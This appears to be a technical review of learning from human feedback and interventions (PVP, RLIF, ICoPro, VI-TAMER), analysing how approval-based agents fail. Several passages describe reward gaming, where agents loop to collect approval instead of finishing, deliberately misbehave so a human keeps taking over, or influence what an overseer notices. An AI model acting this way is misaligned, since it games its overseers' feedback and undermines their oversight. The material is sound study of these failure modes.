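A learned advantage function, written Â∗, contains errors, and its highest value in a state is rarely exactly 0. Comparisons between segments of equal length also cannot identify its overall level, because adding the same constant to every step changes both totals equally and leaves the predicted choices the same. In a task that can end, that constant may determine whether the agent tries to finish.

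Knox and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using Â∗ in small grid worlds. A greedy agent took the action with the highest Â∗ in each state. A propagating agent treated Â∗ as a reward and maximized its long-term sum. The researchers generated all the preferences from the regret model, so the experiments do not test what happens when people judge in some other way.

They first subtracted each state's maximum value from the values of all its actions, so that the highest value in every state was 0. The two agents then performed the same in all 90 grid worlds, as the theorem predicts. Without this correction, the outcome depended on loops, which are segments that return to the state where they began. If any loop has a positive total, the propagating agent keeps circling and never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent's total keeps falling while it stays in the task, so it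 heads for an exit.

Either tendency can be right, depending on the task. When the task calls for finishing, the greedy agent should do better if loops are positive, and the propagating agent should do better if they are negative. When the best behavior is to continue forever, the reverse should hold. Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs, varying the grid world, the number of preferences, the length of the segments and the noise in the choices. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible.

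An approval model can cause a similar problem. Suppose the designer scores each action by its predicted probability of approval minus 1. A model that is 95% sure of approval gives the action −0.05 instead of 0. At γ = 0.99, a report that takes 23 such steps to finish has a value of about −1.03. If abandoning the request scores −1 and ends the task, the assistant will abandon it, even though the overseer would approve every step of the report. This cannot happen at γ = 0.9, because even an endless series of these steps adds up to only −0.5.

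Knox and colleagues tested a remedy that treats a finished task as if it continued in an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave and where every step earns 0. They included some of these steps in the segments for comparison. The learner then had to score ordinary steps relative to steps with a known value of 0, so the overall level of its scores was no longer arbitrary. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest value in each state closer to 0 at every training set size. The added steps much improved the propagating agent's performance but hardly changed the greedy agent's. The propagating agent still often had some arbitrary bias toward or against finishing.

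Knox and colleagues advise against the more direct correction of subtracting each state's maximum, because it could change the best policy if people had actually judged by partial return. With yes-or-no verdicts, subtraction would also turn every rejection into a zero in states where the overseer rejects all actions, so the assistant would no longer learn that accepting the noon deadline leads to a dead end.

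### Why Knox and colleagues prefer the greedy agent

Treating advantage as reward has one clear benefit. In 100 grid worlds, Q-learning learned faster from Â∗ than from the true reward, because the immediate score already reflected what would follow. But the greedy agent can act on Â∗ at once, without the computation or poor early behavior of trial and error. Adding a constant to Â∗ does not change the greedy agent's choices, and the agent has no reason to seek out loops. Knox and colleagues could not explain what determines whether a learned function contains a positive loop, so a designer cannot easily tell in advance whether a propagating agent will seek one out. They answer "No!" in their presentation slides to the question of whether to use Â∗ as a reward.

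The paper also uses the result to explain a puzzling choice in the training of InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Developers trained both with a learned score for each response, and optimized each response as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting γ to 0. If the score is a reward, this ignores the rest of the conversation for no stated reason. If it is an optimal advantage, the score already accounts for the rest of the conversation, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct at any γ. This interpretation depends on whether the people who compared responses considered the rest of the conversation, which the chatbots' success does not establish.

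There is still a reason to learn a true reward function and propagate it. An advantage function combines what people want with how the world worked when they judged. If the office began to receive its figures in the morning, accepting a noon deadline would become a good choice, but an assistant with stored advantages would keep declining. An assistant that had learned the overseer's rewards could work out the new answer. Knox and colleagues also recommend the regret model for learning such rewards. But the learner must then re-estimate the optimal advantages every time it adjusts its guess about the rewards, and doing this in systems as large as language models remains a research problem.

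## Spreading labels from human interventions to unjudged actions

Knox and colleagues' theorem requires a score for every action in every state, but a real overseer judges only a small share of what an agent does. The simplest solution is *behavior cloning*, which trains the policy to repeat whatever the overseer did or approved. This works in states that resemble the examples.

Suppose the office assistant copies approved actions and slips on one step in a thousand. Suppose also that a slip takes it somewhere the examples do not cover, such as the wrong client's folder, and that every later step is wrong too. A 10-step task will contain 0.055 wrong steps on average, and a 100-step task about 4.9, or about 90 times as many. This is called *compounding error*. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain in *RLIF* that the losses of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the task's length.

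One remedy is to collect examples in the states that the learner itself reaches. In DAgger, an expert says what they would have done in each of those states. In a variant, HG-DAgger, the expert watches and takes over when the learner goes wrong, and the learner copies what the expert did. If the expert is close to optimal, losses grow only in proportion to the task's length. But HG-DAgger learns nothing from the steps where the expert didn't take over.

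### How Proxy Value Propagation works

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) also use those steps in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. Their method, PVP, needs no reward function.

1. In state s the agent proposes an action, aₙ, while a person watches.
2. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead. The system stores s, aₙ and the next state s′ in a *novice buffer*.
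3. If the person presses a button, their own action, aₕ, goes ahead instead. The system stores both actions, with s and s′, in a *human buffer*.
4. Training draws equal numbers of records from the two buffers, so that the agent's own experience does not swamp the rarer takeovers.
5. Training adjusts the network that estimates Q to reduce the sum of two losses, and the policy learns to choose actions with high Q.

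The *proxy value loss* pulls the human's action toward +1 and the overridden one toward −1:

J_PV = average over the human buffer of [ (Q(s,aₕ) − 1)² + (Q(s,aₙ) + 1)² ]

The *temporal-difference loss* is Q-learning's correction with the reward deleted:

J_TD = average over both buffers of [ Q(s,a) − γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′,a′) ]²

Here a is the action that went ahead, and Q̂ is a copy of the network that lags slightly behind it.

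An action that the person lets pass gets no label. Peng and colleagues treat the lack of intervention as consent, but the action's value comes entirely from the state it leads to. Suppose the best action in some state has a label of +1. At γ = 0.99, the setting in all their PVP experiments, an action that leads straight to that state has a value of 0.99. An action n steps before the labeled one has a value of 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.970 at three steps and 0.605 at fifty.

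The assistant can use these values to get out of the wrong folder. Nobody has labeled any actions there, but suppose the assistant has wandered in and out before, so the novice buffer contains the step back to the client's request. If the overseer's action at that point is labeled +1, going back is worth 0.99. Drafting from the wrong folder is worth 0.605, because it reaches a labeled action only 50 steps later. A cloned policy has no such values to compare. However, if the assistant had never taken the step back, the network's value for that step would be an arbitrary estimate.

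### Why the labels are values and not rewards

A more obvious design would give the agent a reward of +1 whenever the human is in control. At γ = 0.99, a takeover that never ended would be worth 100. Peng and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, and the agent failed to learn anything however much the human intervened. They point out that the agent's best strategy under this reward is to misbehave constantly so that the human always takes control. They could not offset this with a reward of −1 for the overridden action, because that action was never carried out and there is no next state from which to calculate its long-term value.

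In PVP, the labels set values directly and are not summed. If every estimate in a table starts between −1 and 1, all of them stay in that range, because each update moves an estimate toward +1, −1 or 0.99 times another estimate. Each step around a loop multiplies a value by 0.99, so going around the loop can't make it larger.

The two losses conflict on human actions, which appear in both because they were carried out. If the losses have equal weight, the value of the human's action settles halfway between 1 and γ times the value of the next state. A takeover that leads to a state with value 0 would therefore have a value of 0.5, and an action three steps earlier would have a value of about 0.485.

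A neural network can still produce estimates outside the range, but the squared terms in the proxy value loss pull them back. The expanded loss also contains the term 2[Q(s,aₙ) − Q(s,aₕ)], which is the core of an earlier method called Conservative Q-Learning. Minimizing this term alone would push the two values apart without limit. When Peng and colleagues used the Conservative Q-Learning loss in a driving simulator, the agent completed 27% of its test routes, compared with 73% for PVP.

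### What the driving experiments found

Five college students with driver's licenses and video game experience trained the agents. The fullest comparison comes from MetaDrive, a simulator with heavy traffic and obstacles, where people took over with a keyboard. TD3 and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that had access to the simulator's reward. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) imitates people's actions but gives takeovers extra weight.

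| Method | Steps under human control | Total steps | Crashes in training | Test drives completed | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| PVP without the temporal-difference loss | 13,500 | 40,500 | 70 | 22% | 1.28 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 47% | 1.46 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 5% | 1.98 |
| Behavior cloning | 30,000 | – | – | 7% | 2.17 |
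| TD3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |

The second row is the best evidence for propagation because removing the temporal-difference loss cuts the completion rate from 86% to 22%, with about the same amount of human data as in the first row. PVP also needed less than half as much human control as IWR and HG-DAgger. The exact rates deserve some caution because Peng and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint and ran some of the human experiments only once.

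The safety results are mixed. PVP caused far fewer crashes during training than the algorithms without a human, but once trained, its agent crashed about twice as often per drive as TD3's. Peng and colleagues do prove a bound on how often the human and agent together violate the human's intentions during training. Let κ be the share of steps on which a bad action slips past the human, ε the human's own error rate and ψ the share of steps on which the human intervenes. The discounted number of violations is then at most

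(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

With κ and ε at 1%, ψ at 37% and γ at 0.99, this comes to 1.37, compared with 100 if every action were a violation. The proof assumes only that a person can override the agent, so it would apply equally to HG-DAgger. It does not cover the agent driving alone.

In CARLA, another driving simulator, PVP completed 73% of its test routes after 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them human. IWR completed 60%, and TD3 completed none after a million steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, training PVP took 16 minutes and 1,200 human steps. Participants rated PVP 4.8 out of 5 for doing what they intended, 4.8 for performance and 4.7 for lack of stress. They rated IWR 4.0, 3.7 and 4.5.

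### From simulators to robots

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot from scratch. They added a cloning loss to PVP to keep the policy close to what the human did. Each run needed about 7 minutes of human supervision and finished within 15 minutes.

In a corridor, the trained robot drove straight to the other end in all 20 trials, while a cloned policy with a similar amount of human data succeeded in 5. The cloned policy often got stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. In another task, the four-legged robot had to follow a person who walked off sharply to one side, which nobody had done during training. It succeeded every time, and the cloned policy never did. Propagation should make this kind of recovery possible, but the robots also had corrections in states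 they had reached themselves. The experiment didn't include a version without the temporal-difference loss, so we can't tell how much each helped.

A human's correction can also be applied to states the agent is predicted to reach. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, predict where the agent would go if it kept repeating its overridden action. They train it to prefer the human's action in the next L predicted states as well. If L is too small, the agent learns nothing about the danger ahead, but if L is too large, it learns to apply the correction where it no longer fits, such as steering left long after passing the obstacle. In three test environments, the method learned faster than PVP.

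### Treating an intervention as a penalty

People can often tell that something is going wrong without knowing how to fix it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The agent should learn to avoid situations that call for slamming on the brakes, rather than learn to copy the driver.

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. This amounts to scoring approval as 0 and rejection as −1, with silence counted as approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from these rewards, and bootstrapping carries the penalty back to the last point at which the agent could still have avoided the takeover.

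Because RLIF does not have to copy the expert, it can outperform one. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of different skill. In the informed condition, the expert usually stepped in when a reference value function rated the agent's action clearly worse than the expert's own. In the random condition, the timing carried no information. These are the scores on a simulated walking robot, where 100 is the reference for an optimal expert:

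| Expert's own score | RLIF, informed | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger, threshold | HG-DAgger, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |

In the threshold condition, the expert stepped in when the agent's action differed enough from the expert's own. With the weakest expert, RLIF scored 103 with informed interventions and 19 with random ones, so it learned from the timing of the interventions. With a real person and a real robot arm, RLIF learned to insert a peg with 100% success after about 20 minutes and to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

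Luo and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let V∗ be the best achievable value under the true reward, V_exp the value of the expert's own behavior and V_ref the value of the reference policy by which the expert judges the agent. The learned policy falls short of V∗ by at most

min(V∗ − V_ref, V∗ − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

where δ is how much worse the agent's action must be before the expert steps in, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the expert's or the reference policy's choices. A clumsy expert who is a good judge can therefore train a good agent. The matching bound for DAgger contains only V∗ − V_exp, so it depends on how well the expert acts. The RLIF guarantee assumes that interventions follow the value gap more often than not, and that the expert's own behavior would not trigger one. The last term can also be large. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, it is 2.

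Timing still matters when the overseer is automated. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a learned value estimate triggers the takeovers, and poor calibration can make them come too early or too late.

### Combining corrections with a rough reward

A designer who can write down an approximate reward, called a *proxy reward*, can propagate it as well as human labels. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combines a proxy reward with occasional corrections. In its method, ICoPro, a labeler looks at short recordings instead of watching the agent live, and may name a better action for one of the steps.

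In each round, the agent collects experience and corrections, then trains on the corrections alone, and finally runs Q-learning on the proxy reward while continuing to train on the corrections. During Q-learning, it also treats the choices of an earlier copy of its network as labels for states that nobody has corrected. This keeps it close to what it has already learned.

ICoPro uses corrections to rank actions, without fixing their values. For a corrected action a_L, the *margin loss* is

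maxₐ [ Q(s,a) + l(a_L,a) ] − Q(s,a_L)

where l is 0 for the corrected action and a fixed margin for any other. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the corrected action is worth 19 and another action is worth 20. The loss is 20.5 − 19 = 1.5, and it disappears only when the corrected action leads by at least 0.5. PVP's labels would fit badly here. If the proxy reward made ordinary actions worth about 20, a label of +1 would make the human's choice look terrible.

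Jiang and colleagues labeled at most 1% of the steps in each experiment. In the Atari game Boxing, with a trained program as the labeler, they got these average scores with the larger of two label budgets:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| The labeler itself | 66 |
| ICoPro | 62 |
| Corrections alone, in the style of HG-DAgger | 25 |
| PVP with the proxy reward | 13 |
| PVP | 8 |
| Proxy reward alone | 2 |

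PVP was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Jiang and colleagues had adapted it to sparse corrections, and it had no live takeovers to learn from. In Pong, ICoPro matched its labeler's score with 375 labels, while an earlier method needed 10,000. ICoPro also performed robustly when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random.

A test with a real person in the game Seaquest showed why the corrections matter, because the proxy reward never properly credited rescuing divers. With fewer than 500 human labels, ICoPro rescued 3.2 divers per game, compared with 1.9 for the simulated labeler and 2.1 for a policy cloned from the same human labels. ICoPro has no guarantee comparable to RLIF's, and Jiang and colleagues leave open how wrong the reward and the corrections can be before they stop compensating for each other.

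### Credit or blame for the step before a takeover

PVP and RLIF give opposite values to the action before a takeover. Suppose the assistant opens last month's summary and is about to draft from it, when the overseer steps in and fetches the current figures. PVP labels drafting −1 and fetching +1. Opening the summary led to a state whose best action is worth 1, so it gets 0.99. RLIF gives opening the summary −1. PVP's value is right if the overseer doesn't mind the assistant opening the summary as long as it then fetches the current figures, while RLIF's is right if opening the summary was the mistake.

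In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm over about 200,000 steps. They tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. The quality of its latest action hardly predicted when they took over. This is a problem for RLIF, which puts the whole penalty on the last step before a takeover, though bootstrapping can carry some of it back to earlier steps. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover, with less on the earlier ones. It penalizes only the first few takeovers in each episode, so that the penalties do not dominate the reward for finishing.

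The participants' corrections were also poor. On average, their actions implied a path to the goal about 3.2 times as long as necessary, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal. PVP labels all these corrective actions +1. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) argues for copying people only where their interventions are reliable, and relying on learned Q-values elsewhere.

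Q-OIL adds a bonus to human actions but keeps the bonus from spreading to the steps before a takeover. It learns one value estimate from the task reward alone and another that includes the bonus, and it bootstraps both from the task estimate. With a single estimate in a small grid world, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before the goal. On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of trials. A version without the bonus never succeeded, although people had controlled the robot for more of its training.

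These results are consistent with PVP's gain from propagation, because Q-OIL has a task reward to carry information back through time, whereas PVP has only the labels. A designer with a usable task reward therefore has less reason to propagate human labels, and some reason not to.

### What the agent learns to seek and avoid

Without a task reward, the agent heads for places where people gave labels. Suppose a car can take a quiet road, where nobody has needed to intervene, or a dangerous junction, where people have often corrected it. If the junction is two steps from a labeled action and the quiet road is 20 steps away from one, PVP assigns them values of 0.980 and 0.818, so the car takes the junction. Peng and colleagues did not test for this tendency. It cannot have been overwhelming in their simulators, since the agents reached most of their destinations, but an agent that planned ahead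 with a learned approval model could seek out labeled places much more effectively.

RLIF has the opposite bias, because it teaches the agent to avoid interventions, whatever the reason for them. When the overseer looks away, everything the agent does scores 0, the best possible score, so an agent that can influence what the overseer notices may benefit from doing so. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from an attentive overseer. Suppose the overseer always takes over payroll reports because the salaries are confidential. An RLIF assistant gets −1 for accepting a payroll request and 0 for stalling the client, so it learns to stall. PVP assigns +1 to whatever the overseer does after taking over, so a PVP assistant learns to compile the salaries itself.

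## Loops that collect approval

An agent that seeks situations where it earns approval may have no reason to leave them. Suppose the office assistant has a finished draft. It can submit the draft, which the overseer approves and which ends the task, or reopen it, which the overseer rejects because the draft was ready. If it reopens the draft, it then revises and proofreads, and the overseer approves both steps as the right things to do with an open draft. The assistant then has a finished draft again.

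Each trip around this loop takes three steps, so looping forever is worth the value of one trip divided by 1 − γ³. At γ = 0.9, three ways of scoring the verdicts give these values:

| Approve | Reject | Submit now | One trip around the loop | Loop forever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 1.71 | 6.31 | Loop |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.62 | Loop |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3.69 | Submit |

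The assistant finishes the task only under the last scoring. At γ = 0 it would submit under all three, because it would compare only the verdicts on submitting and reopening. Looping becomes the better choice once γ reaches about 0.54 under the first scoring and 0.81 under the second.

In the second row, one trip around the loop is worth less than submitting, but the assistant can still submit afterwards, for a total of 0.71 + 0.729 = 1.44. A larger reward for submitting would fix this only if it exceeded 2.62 at γ = 0.9, or about 32.7 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, no finite reward would be enough.

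### People approve more than they reject

Loops like this are more likely when people approve freely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) linked positive circuits to human feedback and gathered evidence on how people give it. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. Over whole sessions, about 70% of the feedback was positive.

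Knox and Stone found the same bias in their own data from 46 people. Of these, 27 had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 had taught a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it could reach the top of one. All but one gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, yet their trainers gave mostly positive feedback.

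Designers of earlier systems had mostly avoided the problem by making their agents short-sighted. Programmers who write the reward themselves rarely set γ below 0.9. Six earlier systems that learned from human reward used values of 0.7, 0.75, 0.75, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.99, with the 0.99 used by the system with five-millisecond steps. TAMER used 0. According to Knox and Stone, nobody had noted this pattern before.

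### Testing different discount factors

Between 2012 and 2015, Knox and Stone reported six experiments on how far ahead an agent should look when it learns from people. Four were new user studies, and two reused the recordings from the car task.

In the first experiment, Knox and Stone trained a new agent on each of the 19 approval models from the car task, at discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 agents used up the 400 allowed steps without reaching the hilltop, the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, 18 did. Yet every agent received more predicted reward per episode from its approval model at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and all five were going in circles.

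However, the people in that experiment had been teaching short-sighted agents. They might have responded differently to an agent that looked ahead. To test this, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which learns from a live trainer at any chosen γ. The "VI" stands for value iteration, a method that calculates values by applying the Bellman equation to every state again and again. Four processes run at once:

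1. As in TAMER, the system divides each reward among the agent's most recent actions.
2. The approval model, Ĥ, learns from these scores.
3. Value iteration sweeps through all the states, setting V(s) ← maxₐ [ Ĥ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].
4. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest value in the brackets.

The agent must know where each action leads, but it does not need trial and error to find the best policy. In a maze of 30 squares, VI-TAMER made about 40 sweeps during each 0.8-second step, so it adjusted to new feedback within a few steps. If the agent performed badly, its objective was probably the cause, because it was already maximizing that objective almost perfectly.

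In the second experiment, 42 people trained a simulated robot to find water in this maze as fast as possible. The shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained an agent with one of five discount factors (γ), chosen at random, until the agent had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as γ rose. The reported significance tests imply that all ten agents at γ = 0 reached the water five times, but only one of seven did at γ = 1.

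Of the 42 approval models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, a loop whose undiscounted rewards add up to more than zero. Two-thirds of the trainers gave more positive than negative feedback, but half of those who gave mostly negative feedback also created such a loop. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative feedback than those that did. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only punishment worked.

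### Letting the approvals continue

In an episodic task, an agent stops receiving approval when it finishes, which penalizes finishing. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the task continuing, so that the robot returned to the start as soon as it reached the water.

Suppose submitting a report leads directly to the next request, and the overseer approves every step of ordinary work at +1 and rejects reopening at −1. At γ = 0.9, submitting and continuing is worth 10. Reopening once, going around the loop and then continuing is worth −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 7.29 = 8. The assistant now submits, because new reports earn approval at every step and the loop includes a rejection.

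The three scorings in the first table also now rank policies the same way, because adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the ranking, and multiplying every reward by a positive number never does. If every state has an approved action, the guarantee from the zero-maximum theorem then applies to all three.

The maze results fit this account. These are the numbers of agents that reached the water five times within 300 steps, with dashes where Knox and Stone give no count:

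| γ | Episodic version | Continuing version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 7 of 8 | – |
| 0.9 | 5 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| 0.99 | – | 19 of 23 |
| 1 | 1 of 7 | 12 of 23 |

In the continuing version, success rates did not differ significantly among the discount factors below 1. At discount factors up to 0.9, agents that received a higher ratio of positive feedback now tended to do better rather than worse. The two columns come from separate studies run at different times, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would.

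A later experiment did randomize the comparison, at γ = 0.99, and added a pit closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, falling into the pit also ended the run. With VI-TAMER, a significantly larger share of agents reached the water ten times in the continuing version than in the episodic one.

The pit also shows why Knox and Stone rejected the simpler remedy of making all feedback negative. An agent that loses points at every step learns to leave by the nearest exit. That works if every exit is a success, but here the nearest exit was the pit. Scoring approvals at 0 avoids this problem, unless the overseer also rejects unavoidable steps on the way to the goal.

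Making the task continuing does not remove every loop either. Suppose each new request begins with two steps that the overseer always rejects, perhaps because the available figures are poor. With approvals at +1 and rejections at −1, working through new requests forever is worth −2.62 from the point of submission, while looping on the old draft is worth 2.62, so the assistant keeps the old draft open. With approvals at 0 and rejections at −1, the assistant submits in the episodic version, where submitting is worth 0 and looping is worth −3.69. In the continuing version it loops, because looping is still worth −3.69 but submitting is worth −6.31. A continuing task therefore helps only if real work earns approval at least as steadily as the loop does.

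### What looking ahead gained

If agents at γ = 0 already found the water, a designer needs another reason to use a higher discount factor. Knox and Stone looked for one by testing how well the successful agents from the continuing version handled a changed task without further training.

In the first test, each agent started from each of ten squares off the usual route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents found the water from all ten, and agents with lower discount factors generally did worse. This may be partly because agents trained at different discount factors had visited these squares more or less often.

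The second test blocked the best route two squares before the water. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way within 100 steps, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1 and none at lower values. Some of the far-sighted agents had learned that the water was worth reaching, not just which moves people approved. But more than half of the agents at γ = 0.99 failed, so people's feedback often taught agents a route without a goal they could use to find another.

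### When the agent updates only nearby values

VI-TAMER could update every state because the maze had only 30. In a larger task, an agent has to concentrate its updates on the states it is likely to reach soon. Knox and Stone imitated this with aVI-TAMER, which simulates possible 40-step sequences from the agent's current position and updates the values along them. States near the agent therefore receive far more updates than distant ones.

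The loops returned even though the task was continuing. At γ = 0.99, the median agent took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suggest that the agent loops because all values start at 0 and most feedback is positive, so states look better once the agent has updated them. In their account, the agent stays near these states and keeps updating them, while the squares near the water stay at 0. The trainer cannot approve anything on those squares because the agent never visits them.

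In the office, the assistant might have learned high values for revising and proofreading while its value for whatever follows submission is still 0. It would keep the draft open even if new requests would bring steady approval. Starting all unfamiliar states with high values would encourage the assistant to try them, but the assistant would then do many things the overseer had already rejected and appear not to be learning. Knox and Stone thought a milder version, with initial values close to the average reward, might work, but they did not test it.

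They also repeated the car experiment as a continuing task, with agents that mostly updated states they had recently visited. At γ = 0.99, these agents reached the hilltop about 153 steps sooner on average than in the episodic version. But performance still fell as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

In the episodic maze with the pit, agents using the less capable planner, aVI-TAMER, reached the water ten times more often than agents using VI-TAMER, probably because they were worse at finding positive circuits. A designer who improved a weak learner could therefore lose its good behavior, even with no change in the feedback. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical systems of the time and far-sighted learning as a subject for research.

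### Praise as a message

People might create these loops because they misjudge how much a learner will do for praise, or because they mean praise as something other than a reward to collect. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compared two explanations. If people use feedback as reinforcement, they should arrange rewards so that a learner who collects as many as possible ends up doing the task. If they use it as communication, they give a reward to tell the learner that an action was correct, and the total doesn't matter.

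The participants taught virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house. They responded to each move on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. In the first experiment, 39 people judged isolated moves by 24 different dogs, so the researchers could add up the feedback along any route.

One six-step loop followed the path almost to the house, then returned to the start through the garden. People's feedback for this loop totaled +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total. Most people did not think of the dogs as short-sighted. Of the 39, 35 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing.

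Many people mainly rewarded moves toward the house. A similar number rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could collect rewards just by walking back and forth. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with two new scales, one with only physical rewards and punishments and one with only words. A positive loop was created by 36 of the 40 people using the physical scale and 35 of the 40 using the verbal one, so the effect did not depend on whether the feedback sounded like a message.

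People praised a dog less once it had learned the task. In a second experiment, 37 people watched one dog improve over several days and then walk the six-step loop. The loop's average total was +0.67, and 24 of them gave it a positive total. In a longer version, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, and the average total was no longer clearly different from zero. Even then, people still rewarded correct steps along the path, which could leave other loops with positive totals.

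The strongest test used learners that responded to the feedback. In each of three experiments, 180 people taught one of six learning programs. Four programs maximized reward, and two treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. All six generally learned to stay on the path, but only the last two consistently learned to enter the house. The others returned to collect more positive feedback. The result was similar when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog. Ho and colleagues also showed in simulations that a teacher who mainly rewarded reaching the house could train all six programs, so the task was not too hard for them.

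People did not reduce their rewards for correct intermediate steps when a learner exploited those rewards. In one experiment, they gave slightly more reward to the learners that planned ahead. This can be consistent with the maze study, where trainers gave more negative feedback at higher discount factors, because people can punish an agent for turning back and still praise each step forward. That praise may be enough to keep the loop's total reward positive.

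These experiments used one small grid and imaginary pupils, and a professional overseer might learn to score more carefully. Still, Ho and colleagues note that positive loops are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. A related study, *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. This suggests they don't think punishment works only by being unpleasant.

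A learner can be designed to receive such messages. The two successful programs considered the policies a teacher might want and raised the probability of those that fitted the feedback. Advise treats a yes as a label in a similar way, but these programs compared whole policies instead of single actions. An assistant designed this way would take approval of proofreading as evidence that an open draft needs proofreading, and would have no reason to reopen a finished draft to earn that approval again.

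## Foresight treated as reward

In the draft loop, the overseer approved each step as correct work on an open draft. An overseer may also approve an action because of what it will lead to. Suppose the overseer approves finishing a draft only because the client will soon have the report. If the learner infers that having a finished draft is rewarding in itself, the assistant can earn that reward at every step by keeping the draft and never submitting it.

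In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyze this error, which they call conflating reward and value. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when a healthier ice cream would have suited her better.

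Unlike in approve-or-reject training, rewards in their setting belong to states instead of actions, the person compares short stretches of behavior, and the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an endless run instead of a discounted sum of rewards.

### A mixture of reward and value

Let r be the reward that expresses what the person wants for its own sake, and r∗ the best average reward per step that any policy can achieve. The value V∗(s) is the expected total of r − r∗ from state s onward under the best policy. It measures how much of a head start the state gives. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, for some c above 0, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1,

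c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V∗

The numbers c and k allow for rescaling and shifting, which make no difference in an endless task. The degree of conflation, β, is the weight on value.

The paper's main example has three states and two actions. The goal state is worth M, and ε is the chance of leaving the common state on each attempt.

| State | Reward r | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
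| Common | 0 | middle with probability ε, otherwise common | common |
| Middle | −1 | goal | middle |
| Goal | M | common | common |

In the office, the common state could be waiting for a request, the middle state could be having a finished draft that takes effort to keep current, and the goal state could be delivering the report.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one in the middle state and one at the goal. It earns 0 − 1 + 20 = 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, the best possible average. An agent that goes to the middle state and stays there averages −1 per step, the worst possible.

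The middle state is unpleasant but promising. If the common state's value is set to 0, the middle state's value is 16.76 and the goal state's is 18.88. The middle state's value is high because an agent that starts there skips the 15-step wait, and each of those steps is worth the average of 1.12.

The next table shows what an agent would do if it maximized mixtures of these rewards and values.

| β | r̂ in middle | r̂ at goal | Average r̂ from always moving | Average r̂ from staying in middle | True average of the better policy |
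|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
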